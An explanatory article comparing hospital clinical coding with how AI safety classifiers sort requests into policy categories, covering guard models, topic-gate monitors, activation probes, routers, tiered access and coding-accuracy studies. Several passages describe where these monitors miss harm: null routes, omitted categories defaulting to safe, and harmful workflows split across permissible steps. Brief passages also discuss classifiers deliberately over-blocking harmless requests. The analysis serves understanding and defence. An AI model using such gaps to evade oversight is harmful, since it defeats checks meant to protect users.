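# Classifying free-text requests into policy categories, and what clinical coding errors teach about it

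## What do safety classification and clinical coding have in common?

In both safety classification and clinical coding, a person or program reads prose and picks an entry from a fixed list that other people wrote, and a rule attached to that entry determines what happens next. Safety classification sorts requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, into kinds of harm. Companies that run chatbots use it to decide what a model may answer. Clinical coding translates a patient's record, much of it free text, into codes for diseases and procedures. Health systems use these codes to count illness and, in many countries, to pay hospitals.

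A nurse, a novelist and a person in crisis might all ask a chatbot, in the same words, what dose of a common sleeping tablet would kill an adult. The nurse might ask out of caution, the novelist might need the answer for a plot, and the person in crisis might mean to use it. The chatbot's operator may have separate, sensible rules for medical questions, fiction and self-harm, but the system has to classify the request before it can apply any of them.

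Suppose a hospital doctor discharges an 80-year-old woman with a note that reads: "Fever, confused on arrival. Urosepsis. IV antibiotics, home day 5." Some doctors use "urosepsis" to mean an ordinary urinary infection. Others use it to mean sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that started in the urinary tract. The two illnesses have different codes and prices, so the hospital cannot send a correct bill until somebody decides which one the doctor meant.

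### From the record to a payment

A clinical coder does this work, usually within days after the patient goes home. The coder reads the discharge summary and the rest of the record, lists the diagnoses and procedures, and finds a code for each. The diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which began as a list of causes of death. The World Health Organization now maintains it in numbered revisions. Countries adapt it, and the United States uses a version of the tenth revision called ICD-10-CM. According to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, this version has had 74,879 codes since the October 2026 update.

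American coders follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), a rulebook from the federal agency that runs Medicare (CMS) and the federal health statistics office (NCHS). The coder looks up the doctor's term in an alphabetical index, then checks the code against a structured list, whose notes rule out some combinations of codes and require others. A term with no further detail, such as "appendicitis", normally has a default code, but "urosepsis" has none, and the coder must ask the doctor what it meant. If the doctor replies that the patient came in with sepsis from a urinary infection, organism unknown, the coder enters A41.9 (sepsis, unspecified organism) first and the urinary infection second. If the doctor meant only a urinary infection, the coder leaves out the sepsis code. Under the older American version, ICD-9-CM, coders did not have to ask. AAPC, a professional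 body for coders, explained before the changeover that they coded "urosepsis" as a urinary tract infection by default.

The coder records the doctor's diagnosis rather than making one. Under the guidelines, a doctor's statement that the patient has a condition is enough, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used, so a code can be correct for a patient who never had the disease. The guidelines also set rules for uncertain diagnoses. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" in the final note on a hospital inpatient, the coder enters pneumonia as if it were certain, but if a clinic doctor writes the same words about an outpatient, the coder enters only what is certain, such as a cough or a fever.

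Diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) link clinical codes to payment by sorting hospital stays into payment classes. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the American version in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025). Medicare assigns each stay to one of 772 groups using the principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, up to 25 procedures, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. The principal diagnosis, which is the condition found after investigation to be the main reason for the admission, usually matters most. Medicare creates the 772 groups by splitting most of 346 base groups according to whether the patient also had a complication or a second illness, and how serious it was.

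Each group has a weight, which is the expected cost of its patients relative to the average. For fiscal 2026, Medicare's base rates are $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, a total of $7,277. The payment is that total times the weight, before adjustments for local wages, teaching and other factors. With invented weights of 0.8 for a urinary infection and 1.8 for sepsis, the hospital would receive about $5,800 or $13,100 for the eighty-year-old woman's stay, depending on how the doctor answers the coder's question.

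Risk adjustment uses the same diagnosis codes to pay insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. In a typical scheme, points for a member's age, sex and chronic conditions add up to a risk score, and the insurer receives a base amount multiplied by this score, so an unrecorded condition adds nothing to the payment. Hospitals and insurers therefore both have a reason to record more. Upcoding is assigning a higher-paying code than the record supports. Coding intensity is a broader term for the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for equally healthy patients, and it can rise simply because doctors write fuller notes.

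### From the request to a rule

A harm taxonomy does for a chatbot roughly what the ICD does for a hospital. According to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the builder of a safety classifier first needs a list of risks, which become the classifier's classes, and a guideline for each risk that separates acceptable from unacceptable content. Each risk and its guideline together form a policy category. The classifier is often a guard model, which labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe and may also name the category.

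Lists of safety categories are short. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 categories for the safety benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium. *BELLS-O* (2026) has 11, plus a class for benign requests, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has 29 policies in 12 clusters. Each category is therefore broad, and the fine distinctions that the ICD makes with separate codes have to be written into the guidelines.

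The question about the sleeping tablet shows how much depends on the category. In AILUMINATE, raters judge the chatbot's answer and use the request as context. If the answer counts as specialized advice, which includes medical advice, it passes as long as it has a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and raters do not check its accuracy. If it counts as self-harm, it may describe and inform but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act, and a disclaimer does not exempt it. The rules are somewhat looser for the novelist, since characters in a story may say things that the system may not say in its own voice. But Ghosh and colleagues also bar information beyond common knowledge that would enable self-harm, even if the user shows no bad intent. An answer with a precise figure that is hard to find elsewhere would therefore probably fail, whoever asked.

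Other developers set different rules. Inan and colleagues treat information on methods of self-harm as a violation, and once a person has expressed an intent to harm themselves, they reject even a supportive reply if it doesn't link to health resources. Under the dual-use rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), an answer that gives specific lethal doses with routes and timelines fails even if it includes a disclaimer, whereas a disclaimer can make a medical answer acceptable in AILUMINATE.

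How much doubt a system should tolerate also depends on the category. *HaloGuard 1.0* has zero tolerance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for child sexual abuse material, but treats self-harm support as dependent on context, with a high risk of false alarms. For truly ambiguous answers, Ghosh and colleagues have raters assume benign intent and flag whatever they cannot decide for further review. Like the hospital rule on "probable" pneumonia, this is a convention for choosing a label when the evidence doesn't settle it. The AILUMINATE taxonomy sorts hazardous content but was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm, much as an ICD code records what a doctor wrote without establishing whether the doctor was right.

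A wrong category matters more when it is a decision error, meaning that it also causes the wrong rule to apply. A classifier makes a decision error if it files the nurse's question under self-harm and the nurse gets a helpline number. If an answer breaks the rules on both violent crime and weapons and the classifier identifies only one, the system still blocks the answer. Raters for AILUMINATE don't have to decide which category an unacceptable answer belongs to. In hospitals, 74,879 diagnosis codes feed 772 payment groups, so many coding mistakes must also leave the payment unchanged.

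### How evaluators score a coder or a classifier

Scoring starts from a reference label, which the evaluators treat as correct. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) had a medical officer with coding experience and a coding expert assign the principal diagnosis again for 445 discharges from a Malaysian teaching hospital, without seeing the original codes. A third, senior expert decided when the two could not agree. The resulting label is still a judgment, and if the experts are wrong, a coder who was right is marked wrong.

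In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 50 are unsafe according to the reference labels, and a classifier flags 60, 40 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe requests that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 labels that are right, is 97%, but this is misleading because a classifier that labeled every request safe would reach 95% and catch none of the unsafe ones.

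In both tasks, many items have several labels. Exact match is a harsh measure because it counts an item as right only if every label on it is right. If each hospital stay has five codes and a coder gets each code right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the coder will score 90% per code but only 59% per stay under exact match.

Inter-coder agreement is how often independent labellers give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who labelled at random would also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

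kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two labellers agree on 80 of 100 items and each marks 30 as unsafe. If they marked items at random at those rates, they would both choose "unsafe" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both choose "safe" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Both labellers mark the same 20 items as unsafe, and each marks another 10 that the other marks safe. Kappa is modest because they agree on only half of the 40 items that at least one of them marks unsafe.

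Kappa also depends on how common the unsafe label is. If each labeller marked 10 of 100 items as unsafe and they agreed on 80, they would never have flagged the same item. Chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. So "80% agreement" means very little unless we know how often each labeller flagged items.

### The two side by side

| | Clinical coding | Safety classification |
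|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A clinician who treated the patient | The user who wants the answer; for answers, the model |
| Who assigns the category | A trained coder, often on the hospital's staff | A guard model, or the chatbot itself |
| When | Days after discharge | Before or while the user reads the answer |
| Who gains from a favourable label | The hospital or insurer, through higher payment | The user, who gets an answer that another label would block |
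| Who audits | Second coders who recode a sample; payers and government | The developer's own testers; outside benchmark makers |
| What the label decides | The payment, and the entry in health statistics | Whether the system answers, refuses, adds a warning or points to help |

Clinical coders work after the patient has been treated. At the Malaysian hospital, they finished 72% of the sampled records within three days of discharge and the rest in four days or more. An auditor who finds a mistake months later can still have the bill corrected. A safety classifier works while the user waits, and if it wrongly allows an answer that includes a dose, nobody can withdraw that information once the user has read it.

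The two tasks differ even more in who writes the text. A clinical coder reads a record written by a professional who is legally accountable for the diagnosis and who wrote most of the record to treat a patient. A safety classifier labels a request written by the person who wants the answer, and some of these people will shape the wording to get it. Half of the AILUMINATE test prompts imitate users who know enough about AI safety to try a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Hospitals also have incentives to mislabel, but the organization that assigns the label is often the one that gains from it, whereas with a chatbot the person who wrote the request gains.

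A follow-up question is less useful to a chatbot than to a clinical coder. A coder unsure how to code "urosepsis" can ask the doctor, who has a duty to answer correctly. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, also wants its assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. A chatbot could ask why someone wants to know the fatal dose of a sleeping tablet, but the answer would come from the same person who wants the request granted. A hospital auditor who doubts a diagnosis of sepsis can check the temperature readings and blood cultures in the patient's chart, while the chatbot's operator usually has no comparable record to check.

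## How do safety systems turn a request into a policy category?

An operator who cannot check a user's story has to work from the text of the conversation. Suppose a user pastes in some code and writes, "This is the login page of our clinic's patient portal. Find a security hole and write a script that proves someone could get in." The sender might be the clinic's developer, a tester the clinic hired, or a thief who got hold of the code. The only evidence of permission is the word "our", which anyone can type.

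To apply a rule to this request, a system must decide whether the request touches a sensitive topic (the topic gate), which policy category it belongs to (the category choice) and what that category's rule is for this user (the rule lookup). A mistake at any step can produce the wrong response. Developers arrange the steps differently, and may put the harm taxonomy in a guard model's instructions, in a monitor that checks answers as the chatbot writes them, in the chatbot's own training, or in a policy document supplied with each item.

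### A guard model with the taxonomy in its prompt

Inan and colleagues at Meta made Llama Guard by training a fairly small, seven-billion-parameter language model to write verdicts on chatbot conversations. Its input is a single text with four parts: a numbered list of policy categories and what each covers, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the format for the verdict. An operator can change a few words of the instruction to switch the same model between checking requests before the chatbot answers them and checking answers before the user sees them.

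The model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", it adds a line of category codes. Each code is a letter followed by the category's position in the list, so "O3" means the third category. Operators who find the verdicts too strict or too lax can set their own threshold on the probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe".

The taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning covers crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft, but only when the content fits none of the other five categories. The ICD has similar residual codes for conditions "not elsewhere classified".

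None of the six definitions mentions computers. Llama Guard should output "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning if it classifies the portal request as a plan to break in, and "safe" if it classifies the request as routine maintenance. The guidelines don't cover permission, which is the difference between the hired tester and the thief.

The catch-all, criminal planning, is also by far the largest class in the data. Meta's red team, the staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses, labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 3,915 (58%) fell under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues kept a quarter of the data for testing, which left roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training. Any rule an operator sets for criminal planning applies to theft, kidnapping and hacking.

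Inan and colleagues also trained the model to judge only by the categories in its prompt. For some training examples, they deleted every category that the content violated and changed the label to "safe". An operator who runs a hunting forum can therefore drop the weapons category without retraining the model. But if an operator forgets a category, the model labels everything that belonged in it "safe", with no sign that anything is missing.

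Llama Guard only labels the request, and the operator's own software determines the response. If that software blocks everything labeled "unsafe", the category code has no effect. But if it shows a helpline for self-harm and a refusal for weapons, a wrong code can lead to the wrong response.

### A topic gate followed by a safety reasoner

Checking every message carefully takes a lot of computing power, so some operators sort messages by topic first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes a monitor that does this for two areas, cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. The monitor works alongside the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model.

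A fast topical classifier scans every conversation and determines only whether it relates to one of the two areas. Most conversations presumably go no further. Flagged content goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to work through a policy in writing before it gives a verdict. The safety reasoner determines which part of a threat taxonomy, if any, the chatbot's answer falls into, and blocks the answer if the taxonomy ranks that part as high risk. The monitor thus applies the blocking rule itself, whereas Llama Guard leaves that to other software.

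OpenAI withholds details that would help attackers, but it names some of the restrictions the monitor adds to the model's own refusals. In cybersecurity, the monitor restricts large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and "chained" exploit development, which normally means combining several flaws into one attack. In biology and chemistry, it restricts help with risky laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin.

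The portal request should pass the topic gate easily, since the user explicitly asks for a security hole. Choosing the category is harder. A script that exploits one flaw in one login page is neither a large-scale search nor obviously a chain. But if the model finds two small flaws and its script uses one to reach the other, the answer moves closer to the restricted category, even though the user's words haven't changed. The safety reasoner can account for this because it classifies the answer.

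OpenAI has also added an activation classifier. As a language model produces text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, and some patterns in them tend to come before harmful content. An activation classifier learns to detect those patterns. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists linear probes as a detection method, along with prompted and custom-trained classifiers.

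When an activation classifier in Astra's monitor fires, the system holds back the rest of the answer while a second check judges whether the alarm was justified. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. It pauses first because it can't withdraw a dangerous instruction once the user has read it. OpenAI uses this pause only for higher-risk cases. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

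OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to screen requests by topic. These run alongside an updated version of its older topical classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the safety reasoner. A request in innocent wording might get past one kind of classifier but trigger another.

### Rules that the model learns in training

A chatbot can also learn the rules itself, so it needs no separate label while it answers. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They started with prompts labelled by safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behavior, and a written specification of what the model should do in each category. The full policies were too long to include with every prompt, so they gave a model each prompt with the detailed specification for its category and an outline of the rest.

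The model then wrote out its reasoning, referring to the rules, and an answer. A judge model, also given the category's specification, scored these examples, and the researchers discarded the low-scoring ones. They then deleted the specification from the prompts and trained the chatbot on the remaining examples, so that it had to learn to recall the relevant rules without seeing them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scored new answers against the specification, and training pushed the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers.

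The category choice thus happens mostly before anyone uses the model. If a labeller files a novelist's question about an overdose under self-harm, training on that example teaches the chatbot to apply self-harm rules to fiction. The judge is unlikely to catch the mistake, because it scores the answer against the same wrong specification. Once the model is in use, its output includes no category code for an auditor to check, although its written reasoning may show which policy it applied.

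OpenAI reported in 2025 that its main reasoning models learn its safety policies in this way. It trained Astra to follow more than one rule for the same subject. When a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the model should apply stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods. OpenAI also trained a more cautious boundary for cybersecurity, which it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications) that it would normally accept.

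OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. If both were trained on the same mislabelled examples, they would probably make the same mistakes, and the classifiers would add little protection where the model was weak.

### Policies and specialists chosen at run time

Developers train a traditional safety classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy. The classifier isn't given the policy itself and infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, so developers have to retrain it if the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a pair of downloadable models that take a policy and the content to judge, then output a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. Developers can supply a policy on any subject. OpenAI's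 examples include a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

Llama Guard also takes guidelines in its prompt and can work with new ones, but Meta trained it on examples labelled under a single taxonomy. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply policies, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

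For the portal request, a company that sells security software might write a policy that permits tests on code the user supplies and forbids working attacks on systems that belong to others. The model would have to decide whether "our clinic's patient portal" meets the condition. If it got this wrong, the developer could read its reasoning to see whether the model had misread the request or the policy was vague about what counts as proof of ownership. Llama Guard's two-line verdict includes no reasoning. In both systems, the developer decides what to do with the verdict.

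This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It therefore puts small, fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner in areas such as biology and self-harm, and tunes them to miss as little as possible. In some cases, OpenAI runs the check alongside the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait, and steps in later if the check finds a problem. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

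A system can choose a specialist classifier for each item instead of a policy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that a single guard model has trouble learning every boundary at once, because the test for an agent that deletes emails without permission has little in common with the test for hate speech. Their system, RouteGuard, divides 15 categories among five small expert classifiers, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.

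RouteGuard first passes the conversation to a router, which outputs a set of experts, such as "agent, cyber". Each chosen expert then lists the categories in its own area that the conversation violates, or outputs "none". The final label combines these lists, which suits the data Mo and colleagues collected, where 35% of the unsafe examples violate more than one category. If the router outputs an empty set, which they call the null route, no expert examines the conversation and the system labels it safe.

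The portal request belongs with the cybersecurity expert, which covers cyberattacks, copyright violations and sensitive information. Suppose the request comes from a thief and the router sends it to the expert on non-violent misconduct instead. Mo and colleagues wanted sharp boundaries between experts, so they trained each one to output "none" when a violation lies entirely outside its area. An expert that works as intended will output "none", and the system will label the request safe.

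Terrorism and organized crime is one of the paper's 15 categories, but the appendix that assigns categories to experts leaves it out. This may be only a slip in the write-up, though in a running system the same omission would mean no expert could report that category.

### One cyber request under several rules

Some companies now let the rule depend on who is asking as well as on the category. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply to use it. The current pair dates from November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic recently expanded its two programs for verifying applicants, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

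Anthropic's rules for cyber requests depend on both the type of request and the user's access level. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, users at every access level may have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 blocks other exchanges that Anthropic considers dual-use and potentially risky, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these restrictions for vetted users. These rules may well treat the two parts of the portal request differently. Anyone could ask the model to find the security hole, but getting a script that proves someone could get in might require special access.

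Anthropic also blocks a wider range of uses than the harmful ones it wants to prevent. It chose a larger safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable than earlier ones, and it expects its classifiers to block some harmless or borderline uses. It counts a blocked use as a false positive only if it did not intend to block that use. A clinic's developer whose request was refused within the margin would therefore consider the refusal a mistake even though the classifier was working as Anthropic designed it.

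A safety system can send a request in a policy category to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), listed the affected queries as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A user whose harmless question went to Opus 4.8 would still get an answer, so the false alarm would do less harm than a refusal.

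OpenAI has used a similar method for people in distress. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to particular models. The person in crisis who asks about sleeping tablets might therefore get an answer from a different model than the novelist, if something in the conversation shows the distress.

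In OpenAI's tests, the user's status greatly affected which requests Astra completed. Verified defenders can use a setting called Daybreak Blue. With it, Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks, which are roughly what the portal request asks for, compared with 2.4% without it. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of arbitrary cyber requests even with the setting on, so verification permits some categories of request but not others.

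Verification gives the operator some evidence from outside the conversation, as a patient's chart does for a hospital auditor. This evidence is weaker than a blood culture, which bears on the diagnosis in question. An approved application shows that an organization does legitimate work, but it doesn't show that this particular portal belongs to that organization. OpenAI also lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

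### Where a category error can enter

The portal request can go wrong at each step, in either direction. The table gives an example for each system.

| | Llama Guard | Astra's monitor | gpt-oss-safeguard | RouteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic gate | No separate gate, but a category left out of the prompt counts as safe | The topical classifiers treat the request as ordinary web programming, and the safety reasoner never gets the answer | None, unless the operator puts a fast classifier in front | The router picks the null route or the wrong expert |
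| Category choice | The model labels a test that the clinic ordered as criminal planning | The safety reasoner mistakes a script for a single flaw for a chained exploit | The model accepts "our" as proof of ownership when the policy asks for more | The cybersecurity expert labels a permitted test as a cyberattack |
| Rule lookup | Someone reorders the category list, and the operator's software still uses the old numbers | The system treats a verified tester as an ordinary user, or a thief with a stolen account as a verified one | The operator supplies an outdated policy | The operator's software attaches the wrong response to the label |

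Misses at the topic gate are the hardest to notice, because no later step can correct them and the system records nothing unusual. False alarms there do less harm, since the safety reasoner can examine the answer and clear it. Operators therefore have good reason to let the gate flag far more requests than necessary. This reason is weaker for the category choice and the rule lookup, where a false alarm usually reaches the user as a refusal.

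Misses also add up from step to step. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gate flags 95% of harmful answers and the safety reasoner blocks 90% of those it examines. Together they stop 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A second gate that also flags 95% would raise this to 89.8% if the two gates missed answers independently, but would add nothing if they always missed the same ones. No improvement to the gates could raise the total above 90%, because the safety reasoner misses a tenth of the harmful answers it examines.

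When two categories share a rule, confusing them makes the operator's records wrong without changing the decision. The more a company's rules differ by category and by user, the more of its classification mistakes lead to wrong decisions. Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities allows many harmless requests, but it also means the system must distinguish a search from an attack.

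A system can also label every message correctly and still miss the harm. OpenAI warns that a user can build a harmful workflow from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. The thief could ask for an explanation of the login code one day, for its weak points the next, and later for a test script for an imaginary clinic. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. In both areas it therefore tracks accounts as well as messages. An account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits can lose access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities.

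## How often do clinical coders assign the wrong code?

In *Systematic Review of Discharge Coding Accuracy* (2012), Burns and colleagues gathered 32 British studies that checked hospitals' codes against another source. The median accuracy was 83.2%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 67.3% to 92.1%. Azzeri and colleagues note that the full range was 50.5% to 97.8%. Campbell and colleagues reported medians of 91% for diagnoses and 69.5% for operations in an earlier British review (2001).

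These figures depend on what the auditors treated as correct. Most of the studies in the 2012 review compared the hospital's codes with the patient's case notes or operation notes. The rest used clinical registries, which are specialist databases on a particular disease or procedure. Campbell and colleagues also relied on comparisons with the medical record. If a code disagrees with the case notes, the coder may have made a mistake, or the doctor may have left the diagnosis out of the discharge summary. If it disagrees with a registry, the registry may be wrong. The 83.2% therefore measures the accuracy of the whole recording process, and coders are probably to blame for only part of the shortfall.

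Azzeri and colleagues ran a narrower test at the Malaysian teaching hospital. Their experts worked from the discharge summary and checked only the principal diagnosis, which matters most for payment in Malaysia too. The hospital's coders had coded it correctly in 340 of 445 records, or 76.4%. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the hospital almost certainly missed the health ministry's 90% target. Two earlier Malaysian studies found error rates of 25.2% and 49.8%. Azzeri and colleagues point out that many studies also check secondary diagnoses and procedures, which give coders more chances to make mistakes.

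### Diagnoses that never get a code

A missing secondary diagnosis is harder to detect than a wrong principal one, because somebody has to read the whole chart to notice the omission. In Alberta, Canada, nurses read the charts of three groups of patients at the same four hospitals: 4,008 who went home in the first half of 2003, 3,045 in the first half of 2015, and 9,024 between 2017 and mid-2022. *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities* (2025) compares what the nurses found with what the hospitals had coded for 17 conditions, including diabetes, hypertension and dementia.

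The coders seldom recorded a condition that the nurses could not find. For every condition in every group, at least 97.5% of the patients without it had no code for it. But the coders missed many conditions that patients did have. In 2003, their recall ranged from 39.6% to 85.1%, depending on the condition. In the latest group, the lowest recall was 3.0%, and recall for heart failure had fallen from 69% to 53%. More than a third of the patients in that group with no code for hypertension had hypertension according to their charts.

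Across the 17 conditions, the average gap between how common a condition was in the charts and how common it was in the codes grew from 2.1 percentage points in 2003 to 7.6 in 2015, then shrank to 6.3. Diabetes was the exception. In both 2003 and 2015, coders recorded it for about 85% of the patients who had it, and in the latest group they recorded it for almost 90%.

Canadian coding rules explain much of the difference between diabetes and the other conditions. Coders must record diabetes whenever a doctor documents it, but they record most other conditions only when specific clinical criteria are met. A coder who leaves out well-controlled high blood pressure may be following the rules, but the omission still counts as a miss in the comparison with the nurses.

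The rules don't explain why recording got worse over time. The Alberta researchers suggest that coders had more patients and less time for each, that doctors' notes were incomplete, and that electronic records gave coders more to read. These are plausible guesses that the study didn't test. The reference labels also changed. For cancer and peptic ulcers, the share of patients given the code stayed about the same in each review, while the share with the condition in their charts changed a lot. The definition of peptic ulcer disease also changed slightly between the last two reviews. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from fuller charts or from how the nurses read them.

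The missing codes made little difference when the researchers used the 17 conditions to predict which patients would die in hospital. Predictions from the codes were almost as good as predictions from the nurses' findings. But using the same codes to count Albertans with hypertension would give a badly wrong number.

### Where the errors enter

At the Malaysian hospital, accuracy depended most on whether the doctor had written down a usable diagnosis. Azzeri and colleagues called a discharge summary complete if it named the principal diagnosis in full clinical terms, and incomplete if the diagnosis was blank, illegible, or only something like "unwell", "fever" or "query diagnosis". The coders were right on 81.4% of the complete summaries and about 40% of the incomplete ones (21 of 53).

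Coders' education and experience made little measurable difference to their accuracy. Coders with a degree were right 76.9% of the time, and those without one 75.2%. Coders with at least ten years of service were right 78.9% of the time, and the others 74.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the hospital had only four coders, who each handled about 100 to 110 of the records. Coders without a degree handled 125 records, so that group was probably one person. Training and experience could matter a good deal without showing up in a comparison of so few coders.

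Coders' mistakes may not explain the whole gap between 81% and 40%. The experts who set the reference labels read the same poor summaries, and nobody measured how often they agreed with each other. If a doctor writes only "fever", the expert also has to infer the diagnosis, so some of the coders' "errors" may be cases where the coder and the expert guessed differently.

Incomplete summaries were also rare, at 12% of the sample, and accounted for 32 of the 105 errors. The other 73 errors occurred on summaries that stated the diagnosis clearly. If every summary had been complete, and coders had been as accurate on all of them as they were on the complete ones, accuracy would have risen only from 76.4% to 81.4%. An incomplete summary makes a coding error much more likely for that patient, but better summaries alone would not have brought this hospital near its target.

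For safety classifiers, the figure for incomplete summaries is more worrying, because a short request, such as the question about sleeping tablets, often leaves out the most important fact. Better training can't supply that missing fact.

*Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*, a study of codes for blood clots in the lungs, found that ambiguous documentation by doctors was the largest source of coding errors.

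Coders can also misread a clear note, particularly when the case is complicated. The Malaysian coders were right on 79.4% of the records they finished within three days and 68.5% of those that took longer. Delay may lead to mistakes, but it's at least as likely that difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong. James Cook University's *Humans outperform AI in disease coding test* describes an experiment in which the best of five human coders scored 47% on 100 challenging patient summaries.

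A third source of error is the choice between similar codes. Emergency doctors at four public hospitals in Tasmania assigned codes themselves, and reviewers later graded the results. According to *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026), 66.8% of the codes were accurate and only 4.3% were incorrect. Almost 29% fell in between, probably largely because the codes were true but vague. The error rate is 4% if an auditor accepts those codes and 33% if the auditor counts them as errors.

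Sometimes two similar codes are both acceptable for the same note. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) describes a note that one coder labelled K59.00 (constipation, unspecified) and another labelled K59.09 (other constipation). A professional auditor accepted both, but a study that used either coder's code as the reference would have marked the other wrong.

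The coding rules are the fourth source of error. A coder who applies the inpatient rule on "probable" diagnoses to an outpatient will record a pneumonia that the patient may not have. Injuries are especially hard to code because the American guidelines call for several related codes: one for the injury, one for how it happened and often one for where. A doctor treating a broken wrist may mention only in passing that the patient slipped in the kitchen, and the coder has to know the rule to realize that the kitchen needs a code.

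### Language models as coders

Researchers have tried for many years to automate this work, and early tests of large language models went badly. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave several models the official description of a code and asked for the code. The models saw no patient record and could not look anything up. GPT-4, the best of them, produced the exact code for 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM descriptions and 45.9% of descriptions from the older ICD-9-CM. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 1.5% and 1.2%.

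This test mostly measured memory, and human coders don't memorize the ICD either. GPT-4 did much better on codes that hospitals use often. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted by frequency of use, it gave the right code or an equivalent one 78% of the time. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the researchers worked, said in its press release that the task was artificial and models might do worse in real use.

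Letting models look up codes removes much of the memory problem. In *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026), a search engine found candidate codes for 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, and a language model then picked one for each. Of 33 models, 28 scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. But the codes came from a much smaller classification for primary care, and a short expression is far easier to code than a whole hospital stay. In the James Cook University experiment, ChatGPT scored 22% on the 100 hard summaries, less than half the best human's score.

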